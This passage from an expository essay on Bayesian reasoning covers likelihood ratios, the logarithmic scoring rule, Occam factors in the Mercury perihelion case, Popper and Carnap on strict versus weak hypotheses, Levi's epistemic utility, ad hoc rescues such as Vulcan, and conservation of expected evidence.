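After one 51, the precise and vague models are equally probable, because the vague model started out ten times as probable but gave 51 a tenth of the probability that the precise model did. The figures are also close to the 25%, 25% and 50% that we initially gave to a fixed price, a price within a group and a wandering price, because a single price can't show whether prices change. It can only show which fixed price or group is still possible. The second 51 is evidence about whether prices change, and it raises the precise model's probability to 89%.

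The last column starts again from the priors, with the prices 52, 51 and 58. The precise model gives this series a probability of 1/990 × 0.9 × 1/990, or about 0.92 in a million. That is slightly less than the one in a million that the ignorant model gives every series of three prices. The vague model gives it 729 in a million, far more than either of the others.

A precise model therefore does better than a vague one only if its predictions are accurate enough. In this example, the precise model gains a factor of 10 over the vague model each week the price ends in 51 and loses a factor of 89 each week it ends in another number in the fifties. If the price always ends in the fifties, the precise model does better in the long run only if the price ends in 51 in at least about two-thirds of weeks.

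### The logarithmic score

We can also score forecasters on the probabilities they state, but the obvious way of doing so rewards them for claiming more certainty than they have. Suppose a light flashes red 50% of the time, blue 30% and green 20%. A forecaster divides a dollar of play money among the colours and wins whatever she put on the colour that flashes. If she divides it 50, 30 and 20, to match her beliefs, she wins 38 cents on average. If she puts it all on red, she wins 50 cents on average.

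Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Several rules are proper, and Yudkowsky picks one by adding another requirement, which is that the total score must not depend on how we divide up the predictions. Suppose the forecaster gives green a probability of 60%, green flashes, and she then gives blue 25% for the next flash, which is blue. We could equally say that she made one prediction, giving 60% × 25% = 15% to "green, then blue". Both descriptions should lead to the same total:

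score(0.15) = score(0.60) + score(0.25)

The logarithm is the function that turns multiplication into addition in this way, so the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, the unit is the bit. A probability of 100% scores 0 bits, 50% scores −1, 25% scores −2, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

It remains to check that this rule is proper. If the forecaster moves a tiny amount of probability from green to red, her expected score rises in proportion to

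(frequency of red ÷ probability given to red) − (frequency of green ÷ probability given to green)

She can therefore keep improving her expected score until these fractions are equal for all the colours. Since the frequencies and the probabilities each add up to 100%, the fractions are equal only when her probabilities match the frequencies.

The logarithmic score rewards two skills. A forecaster has good *calibration* if the things she calls 80% probable happen about 80% of the time. She has good *discrimination* if she can tell what will happen from what won't, which lets her make precise predictions and be right. The table shows five ways of answering ten yes-or-no questions, some of them Yudkowsky's.

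| Confidence in each answer | Number right | Probability given to all ten results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | −10.0 bits |
| 99% | 8 | 0.009% | −13.4 bits |
| 90% | 8 | 0.43% | −7.9 bits |
| 80% | 8 | 0.67% | −7.2 bits |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | −0.15 bits |

Someone who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. A forecaster who says "90%" and gets eight out of ten right is somewhat overconfident, but she still scores better because she knows something about the questions. With the same knowledge, she would have scored better still by saying "80%", and much worse by saying "99%". Yudkowsky points out that poor calibration is easy to fix, since anyone who knows the forecaster's record can read her "90%" as "80%". Improving poor discrimination requires better evidence about the questions, so adjusting the numbers doesn't help.

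The difference between two models' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so scoring models this way is the same calculation as updating on their predictions. For the prices 52, 51 and 58, the vague model scores −10.4 bits, the ignorant model −19.9 and the precise model −20.1. Models may also learn from each observation before predicting the next. In *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, MacKay (2003) shows that the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a whole series of data is the sum of its scores for predicting each item from the ones before it.

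### Why the best score can't settle the matter

If we judged hypotheses only by their scores on past data, we would always end up believing one that was made to fit the data. After thirty flips of a coin, the hypothesis that it was rigged to give exactly those results has a perfect score of 0 bits, and its likelihood is more than a billion times as high as the fair coin's. We could make such a hypothesis for any results, so its score can't be a sign that the coin is rigged.

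Prior probabilities prevent this, as they did with ten flips, because we have to divide the small chance that the coin is rigged among all the possible sequences. Thirty flips have about a billion possible sequences, so dividing the chance among them cancels the likelihood advantage of the hypothesis that the coin is rigged to produce the sequence we saw.

Yudkowsky describes a woman who writes down a sequence of twenty coin flips in advance and seals it in an envelope. If the coin then produces her sequence, he would suspect that the coin was rigged, provided she had sealed only one envelope. A million envelopes would be like a million rigged-coin hypotheses, one of which would probably match by luck.

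We get the same result if we treat "the coin is rigged to some sequence" as one hypothesis whose adjustable setting is the sequence. After seeing ten flips, we can choose a setting that fits them perfectly. But before the flips, the hypothesis gave each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1 in 1,024, just as the fair-coin hypothesis did. The two hypotheses therefore have the same likelihood, and the perfect fit is not evidence for rigging over a fair coin.

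When a theory has adjustable parameters, a Bayesian calculates the probability it gives to some data by averaging over all the parameter settings, weighting each by how plausible it was before the data were seen, rather than using only the setting that fits best.

MacKay shows how much this matters with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people would say the rule is "add 4", but the sequence also fits the rule "replace x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11", which makes the next number about −19.9 instead of 15. MacKay first lets the starting number and the number added each be any whole number from −50 to 50. Only one of the 10,201 combinations gives the sequence, so "add some whole number" gives it a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The cubic rule has three fractions to set, and he lets each have a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. Hardly any of those settings give the sequence,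 so its probability under the cubic rule is only about 2.5 in a trillion. Both kinds of rule fit perfectly at their best settings, but the sequence supports the simpler kind by about forty million to one.

When a theory has a single adjustable number, MacKay gives a useful approximation:

probability of the data ≈ probability at the best setting × (range of settings that still fit ÷ range that was possible before)

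He calls the fraction in brackets the *Occam factor*, after the principle associated with William of Ockham that explanations should be no more complicated than necessary. The penalty depends on how much of a parameter's original range the data rule out. Counting parameters can therefore mislead, because a parameter that could only have taken a narrow range of values adds little to the penalty.

### Mercury's orbit

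A dispute in astronomy shows how the penalty applies to real measurements. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun, its perihelion, moves forward slightly on every circuit. Seen from the earth, it advances 5,599 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow wobble of the earth's axis accounts for 5,025 arcseconds and the pull of the other planets for 531. That leaves about 43, which Newton's theory could not easily explain.

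To explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, astronomers suggested an undiscovered planet called Vulcan, a ring of matter around the sun, and a slightly flattened sun. Simon Newcomb suggested in 1895 that gravity might not weaken with exactly the square of distance. Each suggestion included a number that astronomers could adjust to fit the observations. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, had no such number, and it implied an extra advance of 42.9 arcseconds per century in the point where Mercury passes closest to the sun.

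The astronomer and the statistician Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, work out what a Bayesian in the early 1920s should have concluded. They take their data from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity. In 1921 Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds, plus or minus 1.4, which Jefferys and Berger interpret as a standard deviation of 2.0. (A *standard deviation* measures how widely values spread, and about two-thirds of a normal, bell-shaped distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre.) They then compare relativity with a Newtonian theory that has an adjustable number:

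1. If relativity is true, the measurement should follow a normal curve centred on 42.9, with a standard deviation of 2.0. At 41.6 the height of this curve is 0.16.
2. The adjustable theory could push the perihelion either way, and small effects are more plausible than large ones because Newton's theory had worked so well. An effect of 100 arcseconds would also have disturbed the orbits of Venus, the earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Jefferys and Berger therefore use a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50. Measurement error widens it to 50.04, and its height at 41.6 is 0.0056.
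3. Dividing the first height by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 28.6 in favour of relativity.

With the right setting, the adjustable theory fits the measurement exactly, whereas relativity misses by 1.3 arcseconds. The measurement still favours relativity, because the adjustable theory assigned most of its probability to values far from 41.6. Relativity's prediction was risky, since with these assumptions a measurement below about 38 or above about 48 would have favoured the adjustable theory.

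A factor of 28.6 is respectable but not overwhelming. A blog post on the calculation, *Ockham's Razor* (2012), converts it into probabilities. Someone who started with even odds should end up 97% confident in relativity rather than the adjustable theory, and someone who started at 10% should end up at 76%.

### Where did the 50 come from?

The result depends on the standard deviation of 50, which nobody measured. Berger and Sellke (1987) call the same kind of choice "particularly troubling" in discussing a similar test. The table repeats the Mercury calculation with other standard deviations.

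| Standard deviation assumed for the adjustable theory | Factor in favour of relativity |
|---|---|
| 10 arcseconds | about 17,000 |
| 42 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 28.6 |
| 500 | about 200 |
| 5,000 | about 2,000 |

A supporter of relativity could make the rival theory look as bad as they liked by assuming it allowed enormous effects. If the range of allowed effects is infinite, the calculation fails, and MacKay insists that anyone comparing models must use priors that add up to 100%.

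The data favour relativity in every row, but in other cases the choice can change which theory they favour. Suppose one theory predicts that an effect is exactly zero, a rival allows it to have any size, and an instrument with a standard deviation of 1 gives a reading of 2.5. If the rival's predictions for the effect have a standard deviation of 2, the reading favours the rival by 5.4 to 1. If they have a standard deviation of 100, the same reading favours zero by 4.4 to 1. Two scientists who accept the same reading could therefore disagree about which theory it supports because they assumed different standard deviations for the rival's predictions.

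MacKay replies that Bayesians need not apologize, because "there is no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions". He adds that the details of the prior never remove the penalty for flexibility and usually matter less as data accumulate. This is fair. If a theory's supporters won't say which settings are plausible, they haven't said what the theory predicts, and the Bayesian calculation makes the omission obvious. But his reply doesn't settle the disagreement between the two scientists with a single reading, who both applied the penalty and got opposite answers.

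Jefferys and Berger have a better reply, at least for Mercury. They give the rival theory the most favourable prior that seems reasonable. If that prior is a normal curve centred on zero, the factor favouring relativity is at least 27.76, whatever the curve's width. If the prior can have any shape that is symmetrical about zero and falls away on both sides, the factor is still at least 15. The rival can win only if those conditions are dropped. A theory that gave all its probability to an effect of exactly 41.6 would beat relativity slightly, by 0.20 to 0.16. But someone would have had to look up the measurement to propose that theory, so it deserves a tiny prior probability for the same reason as the rigged coin.

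This reply works for Mercury because the measurement was about twenty standard deviations from zero. For the reading of 2.5, the rival wins by 5.5 to 1 under the most favourable prior and loses under a very wide one. The reading therefore doesn't settle the matter without some independent reason to expect a large or a small effect.

Some statisticians doubt that simplicity deserves any reward. *Gelman Against Parsimony* quotes Andrew Gelman, who works in social science, as saying that he has never seen a good general justification for favoring it. If more parameters let him include more information, he considers that "even better". This conflicts less with the Bayesian penalty than it seems, because an extra parameter lowers a theory's likelihood only if the improvement in fit doesn't make up for the parameter values that turned out wrong. In a subject where many causes matter, the improvement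 may often be large enough.

### Refutation as the extreme case

In probability theory, a hypothesis is refuted when it gives zero probability to what was observed. Jefferys and Berger imagine a friend, known for playing pranks, who offers to toss a coin to decide who does a chore. He wins if it lands heads, and you suspect the coin has two heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed rather than fair, so five heads in a row multiply the odds by 32. A single tail multiplies them by zero, and no later run of heads can raise them again. The tail also gives the two-headed hypothesis a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

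*Evidence and Elimination* therefore describes refutation as a "limit case" of a theory's posterior probability collapsing, a limit that most theories never reach. The low-number model still has a probability of 0.3% after one 51, although Yudkowsky says the price has falsified it. Auxiliary assumptions also usually keep a likelihood above zero, since an instrument could nearly always have been faulty.

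The evidence came very close to ruling out the planet Vulcan, which had been proposed to explain Mercury's unexplained advance. *Evidence and Elimination* takes that advance to be 43 arcseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and assumes that Vulcan's effect could plausibly have been about 20 arcseconds in either direction. Those figures alone favour relativity over Vulcan by about 400 to 1. Treating decades of unsuccessful searches for Vulcan as a measurement of its effect, with a result of zero and a standard deviation of 5, raises the factor to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

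That last number is unreliable because it depends on the shape of a normal curve almost nine standard deviations from its centre. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the searches were worthless would reduce the factor to about 400 million, which would still be enough to abandon the Vulcan hypothesis.

A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, so Popper needed a special rule for such a run to count against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A Bayesian, who treats refutation as a matter of degree, can do without this rule as long as she began by giving some small probability to the coin being two-headed. The thousand heads then favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

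But this makes her conclusions depend on which rivals she has thought of. Suppose that the walnuts' price ends in 73 three weeks running. All four models predicted this badly, but the ignorant model did least badly, so its posterior probability rises to 99.99%. Anyone looking at the prices would suspect that they always end in 73, a hypothesis that isn't on the list. MacKay acknowledges that Bayes' theorem doesn't tell anyone how to invent models, and he expects scientists to add new ones when the old ones prove inadequate. But to notice that the old ones are inadequate, scientists have to check whether the best of them predicted the data well, which the posterior probabilities don't show.

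## When a weaker claim is more probable than a stricter one

A strict hypothesis can gain a lot of probability when its prediction comes true, but it can never become more probable than a weaker claim that follows from it. If a strict claim S entails a weaker claim W, then W is at least as probable as S on any evidence. The reason is that W is true in every case where S is true, and perhaps in some others:

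probability of W = probability of S + probability that W is true and S is false

The last term can't be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. Since six is an even number, no information about the die could justify this.

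By the theorem, a claim is always at least as probable as a stricter version of it. This seems to contradict the walnut price example, where a price ending in 51 favoured a model that concentrated its probability on 51 over one that spread it across the fifties.

### Vague models and weak claims

The puzzle comes from an ambiguity in "the price will end in the fifties". It can describe a *vague model*, in which the price moves around at random between 50 and 59. This is a rival to "the price always ends in 51", because the two can't both be true. But it can also be a *logically weak claim*, which is true whether the price always ends in 51, always ends in 52, or moves around within the fifties. The strict hypothesis is then one way for the weak claim to be true, so even evidence for the strict hypothesis can't make it more probable than the weak claim.

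Suppose ten hypotheses of the form "the price always ends in *n*", one for each number from 50 to 59, each have a prior of 1%. The vague model has a prior of 10%, and a model in which every number from 0 to 99 is equally probable each week has the remaining 80%. The columns of the table add up to more than 100% when some of the claims include others.

| Claim | Prior | After 51 | After 51, 51 | After 51, 58 |
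|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 51 | 1% | 35.7% | 90.3% | 0% |
| Some constant number in the fifties | 10% | 35.7% | 90.3% | 0% |
| Wanders at random within the fifties | 10% | 35.7% | 9.0% | 92.6% |
| Stays in the fifties, constant or wandering | 20% | 71.4% | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| Random from 0 to 99 | 80% | 28.6% | 0.7% | 7.4% |

After a first price of 51, "some constant number in the fifties" is exactly as probable as "always 51", because the price has eliminated the other nine constants and the weak claim can now be true only if "always 51" is. The weak claim started out ten times as probable as the strict one. But the probability of seeing 51 was only 10% under the weak claim, averaged over its ten constants, compared with 100% under the strict one, so the two factors cancel.

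The vague model also reaches 35.7%, but only because of the priors chosen here. A second 51 would make "always 51" ten times more probable relative to the vague model, but no series of prices can make "always 51" more probable than "some constant number in the fifties".

### Popper's argument from improbability

Popper wanted scientists to prefer theories that forbid more, and the more a theory forbids, the less probable it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* therefore summarizes his view as "the more improbable a theory is the better it is scientifically". On this view, anyone who always prefers the more probable of two theories has misunderstood what science is for.

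Popper valued theories that are improbable because they forbid a lot, not because the evidence counts against them. Otherwise, "always 58" would become a better theory when the price ended in 51. So his argument is consistent with scientists wanting a strict theory to become probable once they have tested it, as "always 51" does when its probability rises from 1% to 90%.

Part of the argument still holds. Even after two 51s, "stays in the fifties" is more probable than "always 51", and "the price ends in some number" is more probable than either. Someone who wanted only high probability would always choose a trivial claim. So scientists must want something besides high probability, though they may want that too.

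The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whom Popper was attacking, agreed that statements with more content are less probable. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) had based a theory on this link in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They defined a statement's content as what it excludes, much as Popper had defined empirical content, and measured it as 1 minus the statement's logical probability, or its probability before any evidence. Their example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 possible results. "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" excludes 60 of them, and "the first is a woman" excludes 32. If all the results are equally probable, the first statement has a content of 0.94 and a logical probability of 0.06, while the second has 0.5 for both. They call a self-contradiction "too informative to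 be true" because it excludes all 64 results.

Popper and Carnap disagreed about what it means for evidence to confirm a theory. In 1954 Popper argued in an article that it was a serious error to equate a theory's degree of confirmation with its probability. Michalos recounts in *The Popper Carnap Controversy* that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied within months, saying that Carnap had made no such error and that the problem was merely verbal.

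Bar-Hillel's reply has some merit. *Some proposals for the solution of the Carnap-Popper discussion on 'inductive logic'* explains that Carnap's measure is the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, while Popper's measures relate that probability to the one the hypothesis had without the evidence. In the table, a single 51 raises both "always 51" and "some constant number in the fifties" to 35.7%, so by Carnap's measure they are equally well confirmed. But the first is now about 36 times as probable as before and the second only 3.6 times, so a measure of the increase ranks the stricter claim much higher. Deciding how much to bet on a claim requires its current probability, while judging how much the latest result has helped it requires the increase.

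Another Bayesian reply is that scientists don't have to choose between the strict claim and the weak one. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should never accept or reject hypotheses, but only tell the rest of society how probable they are (described in Hempel 1981, *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*). A scientist could then report 90% for "always 51" and 99% for "stays in the fifties" without calling either better.

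Jeffrey himself saw that this doesn't look much like science. Books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probabilities attached. Hempel adds that scientists who only calculate probabilities must still accept the evidence reports they calculate from.

### Weighing information against the risk of error

If scientists do accept hypotheses, they need a way to decide how much risk of error a more informative claim is worth. Hempel had suggested one in 1962. He treated accepting a hypothesis as a decision, with a pay-off in knowledge that he called *epistemic utility*. Accepting a true hypothesis gains the amount of information it adds to what scientists already accept, and accepting a false one loses the same amount. For a hypothesis with content *c* and probability *p*, the expected gain is

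*p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *c* = *c* × (2*p* − 1)

This is positive whenever the hypothesis is more than 50% probable. Hempel showed in the same article that the resulting rule was unreasonable, and he later added that it leads to the *lottery paradox*. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" is 99% probable, so anyone following the rule will accept it. They will also accept the same claim about every other ticket, and so believe that all the tickets will lose while knowing that one will win.

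The philosopher Isaac Levi worked out a better version, which he first presented in his book *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, starts from two opposite failures. An inquirer who cares only about avoiding error will always choose the weakest answer, and one who cares only about information should choose a contradiction. Levi therefore takes a weighted average of the two aims. He gives truth at least half of the weight, so that no false answer can be worth more than a true one. After some rescaling, the expected epistemic utility of accepting an answer is

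*Q* − *qM*

*Q* is the probability that the answer is true. *M* is large for uninformative answers and reaches 1 for an answer that rules nothing out. The number *q*, between 0 and 1, is the inquirer's boldness.

Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, illustrates the formula with a liquid that will turn red, white or blue in a chemical reaction. The probabilities are 90% for red, 9% for white and 1% for blue, and each colour has an *M* of one third.

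| Answer | *Q* | *M* | Utility if *q* = 0.3 | Utility if *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 1/3 | **0.80** | 0.83 |
| Red or white | 0.99 | 2/3 | 0.79 | **0.86** |
| Red, white or blue | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The bolder inquirer accepts "red", although "red or white" is more probable, while the more cautious one accepts only "red or white" and may decide to run the experiment after all. Levi's rule also handles the lottery, because it rules out a possibility only if its *Q* is less than *q* times its *M*. Each ticket has a 1% chance of winning, so if each has an *M* of 1%, even the boldest inquirer won't rule any of them out.

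The formula makes the trade-off explicit but doesn't determine the numbers that go into it. Levi allows *M* to reflect simplicity, explanatory power, or even how well an answer suits someone's political agenda. The result also depends on which question the inquirer asks. Suppose the cautious inquirer asks only whether the liquid will turn red, and keeps all the same numbers. Accepting "red" still has a utility of 0.83 and suspending judgement still has 0.80, but "red or white" is no longer on the list, so the inquirer accepts "red". Levi insists that suspending judgement between any of the listed answers always be an option, but someone still has to choose which answers to list.

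Kyburg (1977), in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, rejects expected epistemic utility, at least for choosing between two hypotheses. He imagines an insect that breeds only once and two hypotheses about its genes. If we mate it with strain A, one type of offspring never appears under the first hypothesis but appears 90% of the time under the second. Strain B does the same with the hypotheses swapped. Strain C points to the wrong hypothesis 5% of the time, whichever is true. If only the expected number of mistakes matters, someone who is indifferent between A and B should also be indifferent between them and C, because C's error rates are the average of theirs. But Kyburg prefers A and B because they offer a chance of certainty.

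This is a good objection to counting mistakes, but it doesn't apply to every measure of epistemic utility. If we start with even odds and use the logarithmic score, the expected score is −0.24 bits after breeding with A or B and −0.29 bits after breeding with C. This ranking matches Kyburg's preference because the logarithmic score depends on how confident we end up, not only on which hypothesis we pick.

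### What strictness can justify

Strictness is a good reason to test a hypothesis early if the test is easy. A single price that doesn't end in 51 rules out "always 51", while "stays in the fifties" might take years to disprove. But strictness can't be the only reason, since "always 73" is just as strict and isn't worth testing once we've seen a price that ends in 51.

Strictness can also be a reason to prefer one claim to another as more informative, most clearly when the two are equally probable. Kyburg gives the example of a statistician estimating an average from a sample. Many ranges are equally likely to contain the true value, and it is common sense to report the shortest. Similarly, after a single observation of 51, "always 51" and "some constant number in the fifties" are equally probable, so choosing the stricter claim adds no risk of being wrong. Choosing "always 51" over "stays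 in the fifties" at that point would lower the probability of being right from 71% to 36%, and whether that is worth it depends on what the claim is for.

Strictness is never a reason to believe a hypothesis before it has passed a test. Afterwards, strictness is only part of the reason, because the prior still matters. If "always 51" had started with a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, two prices ending in 51 would have raised that to only about 0.1%.

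A stricter claim may be no use for deciding what to do, even if it is true. Hempel discusses a company that has made a large batch of tablets and must decide whether to sell them. Too much of the active ingredient is toxic and too little does nothing, so the company needs to know whether the amount in every tablet is within a safe and effective range. Hempel assigns a utility of +200 to selling good tablets, −1,000 to selling bad ones, −60 to withholding good ones and +300 to withholding bad ones. If the tablets are 75% likely to be good, selling has an expected utility of −100 and withholding +30, so the company should withhold them. It should sell only if the probability is above about 83%.

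A weak claim is enough to act on when the same action is right in every case it allows. A company should sell its tablets as long as the amount of active ingredient in each one is within the acceptable range. A claim about the exact amount in each tablet would be stricter and less probable than a claim about the range, and it wouldn't help the company decide. "Every tablet contains some of the active ingredient" is weaker and more probable than the claim about the range, but it allows both useless and toxic doses, so the company can't use it to decide whether to sell.

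## Predicting in advance and explaining afterwards

The calculations so far assumed that each hypothesis has fixed predictions. But people often decide what a theory predicts only after seeing the result, and a theory that seemed to rule out many results can end up ruling out none. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a fable about a physics teacher who shows her students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. They touch the plate and find that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm, because she turned it around before they came in. When she asks them to explain this, some suggest air currents and others suggest strange patterns in the metal.

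The students would never have predicted that the side next to the radiator would be cool, but once they had felt it, they found explanations that seemed to fit. Yudkowsky points out that probabilities must total 100%, while no such limit applies to this feeling of fit, so "air currents" can seem to fit both a cool near side and a warm one. A student who had put 90% on "the near side will be warmer" would have had only 10% left for everything else, and would have noticed that something was wrong when the near side felt cool.

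### Uranus and Mercury

Even the best theories can lose strictness in this way, because they imply observations only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. If a theory and two assumptions together imply that a planet will be in a certain place, and it isn't there, we can deduce only that at least one of the three is false. Philosophers call this the *Duhem-Quine thesis*, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

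*Karl Popper, meet the Hydra* describes how nineteenth-century astronomers twice kept Newton's theory of gravity when observations contradicted their predictions, and blamed another assumption instead, with opposite results. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables of the future positions of Uranus, but the planet soon strayed from them, and then from the new tables that astronomers made. They suspected that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, though they could have concluded that Newton's theory was false. By 1846 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams had independently calculated where this planet had to be, and observers found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

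In 1859 Le Verrier met a similar problem in the unexplained advance of Mercury's orbit. He again suspected an unknown planet, Vulcan, this time so close to the sun that the glare would hide it. People reported seeing it in 1859, in 1860 and during a solar eclipse in 1878. Astronomers could work out from each report when they should see it again, but they never did. These failures didn't refute Newton's theory of gravity, because a belt of asteroids might have had the same effect on Mercury's orbit. Some astronomers were still looking for Vulcan in 1908, but this time the theory was at fault.

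Le Verrier's second guess was still reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that astronomers in the 1840s were 99% sure of Newton's theory and 90% sure that they knew every large planet. Suppose also that the two beliefs were independent, and that an anomaly would appear if either was false. The chance of an anomaly was 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. Once one appeared, the probability of Newton's theory should have fallen from 99% to 91%, and the probability that the list of planets was complete from 90% to 8%. The anomaly counts against both beliefs, but much more against the less secure one. After the discovery of Neptune, astronomers had even more reason to look for a planet first.

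Scientists can limit this freedom by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately, though this takes a lot of work. *Karl Popper, meet the Hydra* describes the effort at LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015. One summer its instruments picked up puzzling signals, which turned out to come from ravens cooling their beaks on frosty pipes. LIGO has two sites about 3,000 kilometres apart, so a raven at one can't explain a signal that arrives at both.

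### Which rescues are acceptable?

Popper objected to saving a theory with an *ad hoc* conjecture, but not to every attempt to save one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes his definition of such a conjecture as one introduced to explain a particular difficulty but that "cannot be tested independently". Conjectures of this kind conflict with the aim of making theories more testable. When Uranus departed from the orbit predicted using Newton's theory, proposing Neptune made the theory easier to test, because astronomers then knew where to point a telescope. Proposing an undetectable influence on Uranus would have explained the same departure but implied nothing else that astronomers could check.

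Popper also argued, mistakenly, that ad hoc rescues are circular because the anomaly is the only reason to believe the hypothesis that explains it. Footprints in the snow can be our only evidence that someone walked past, and the walk still explains them.

Vulcan was as acceptable as Neptune by Popper's definition, because anyone could look for it. So we can use the definition to identify rescues of a theory that we could show to be false if they are, but not to predict which ones will turn out to be true.

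The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a *hard core* of claims that its supporters never give up, surrounded by a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to deal with anomalies. He called a programme *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts some novel fact, and *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions come true. The hypothesis of Neptune was progressive in both ways, while the hypothesis of Vulcan was only theoretically progressive.

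Lakatos's standard fits our judgement of the two cases, but we can apply it only in hindsight. In 1860 nobody could have known whether the search for Vulcan would succeed, and Lakatos compares programmes only over the long run. His standard therefore has the same weakness as a prediction without a deadline, because a supporter can always say that the next success is still on its way.

A rescue can also be suspicious because it clashes with what we already know. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning substances release something called phlogiston. When it became clear that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. But many other things get lighter when they burn, and no known substance had negative weight.

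Scientists sometimes rescue a hypothesis by discarding an observation. The eclipse expeditions of 1919 produced three results, and one of the two from Sobral in Brazil seemed to contradict Einstein. The astronomers rejected it, saying that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends them, arguing that the claim about the mirror had itself passed a serious test. Robert Hudson replies that there were legitimate reasons at the time to doubt it. Mayo and Hudson rightly focus their disagreement on the evidence about the mirror.

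### Expected evidence has to balance

Probability theory sets a limit on how much any hypothesis can gain from whatever happens. Take a hypothesis H and a possible observation E. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that E and H are both true is the probability of E multiplied by the probability of H given E. The same goes for "not E", so

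P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

The prior is therefore a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers it averages, so if seeing E would raise the probability of H, failing to see E must lower it. Since P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, we can rearrange the equation to compare the two changes:

P(E) × (P(H|E) − P(H)) = P(not E) × (P(H) − P(H|not E))

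The expected rise in confidence equals the expected fall. Yudkowsky notes that the two possible changes needn't be the same size, because a small chance of strong evidence on one side can balance a large chance of weak evidence on the other.

Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 50% chance that the planet Vulcan exists, and that an eclipse expedition has a 20% chance of seeing it if it does and no chance if it doesn't. The expedition then has a 10% chance of success, which would raise her probability by 50 percentage points, and a 90% chance of failure, which would lower it by about 5.6 points, to 44%. Multiplying each change by its chance gives 5 points in each direction, so the expected change is zero. One failure lowers her probability only a little, but ten independent failures should lower it to about 10%.

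In *Cautio Criminalis* (1631), Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described a system that broke this rule. A bad life proved the accused guilty, and so did a good one, since witches supposedly tried to appear virtuous. In prison, both fear and its absence were signs of guilt. If she ran away on hearing of the accusation, she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had held her back.

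Any one of these inferences might be reasonable by itself. For example, guilty people may be afraid more often than innocent people. Suppose an investigator thinks that a woman is 50% likely to be guilty and 60% likely to show fear, and that fear would raise the probability of guilt to 70%. Then calmness has to lower it to 20%, because 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If he would say 70% in either case, he should have said 70% before looking at her, and he has learned nothing about her guilt from her behaviour.

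Spee heard the confessions of many accused women, so he could see that the investigators drew the same conclusion from opposite behaviour. Someone who watched a single trial would have heard only one of each pair of arguments and might not have noticed. Writing down beforehand what each result would mean also exposes this problem, because both arguments can then be compared.

The astronomer Carl Sagan's example of a dragon shows a claim becoming less strict with each new explanation. A man says that a dragon lives in his garage, and when visitors see nothing, he explains that it is invisible. When they prepare to measure carbon dioxide, he says that it doesn't breathe. They look for footprints, and he says that it flies. He also says that microphones won't detect it because it makes no sound, and that flour thrown over it would pass straight through.

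The original claim was easy to test, and footprints and bursts of flame from nowhere would have been good evidence for an invisible dragon. The later versions avoid refutation but are less probable. If only one dragon in ten wouldn't breathe, finding no carbon dioxide should divide the odds on a dragon by about ten, and calling it a non-breathing dragon afterwards doesn't restore those odds. Yudkowsky adds that the owner knows in advance which excuse he will need for each test. He may sincerely say that there is a dragon, but he expects the same observations as the sceptics.

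### Does the date matter in itself?

Crediting a theory only for results that nobody knew when its author proposed it would guard against these abuses, but philosophers disagree about whether prediction deserves special credit. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory that predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible.

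Yudkowsky agrees with Keynes on the mathematics, since Bayes' rule takes no account of when someone worked out a likelihood. He therefore calls the rule about advance prediction "a moral custom and not a theorem". Scientists need the custom because people cheat by tinkering with what their hypotheses predict, and the mathematics has no term for this cheating. He advises asking a theory's best advocates what it predicts and writing down their answers before the result comes in. This also protects the theory from opponents who decide afterwards that it should have predicted something else.

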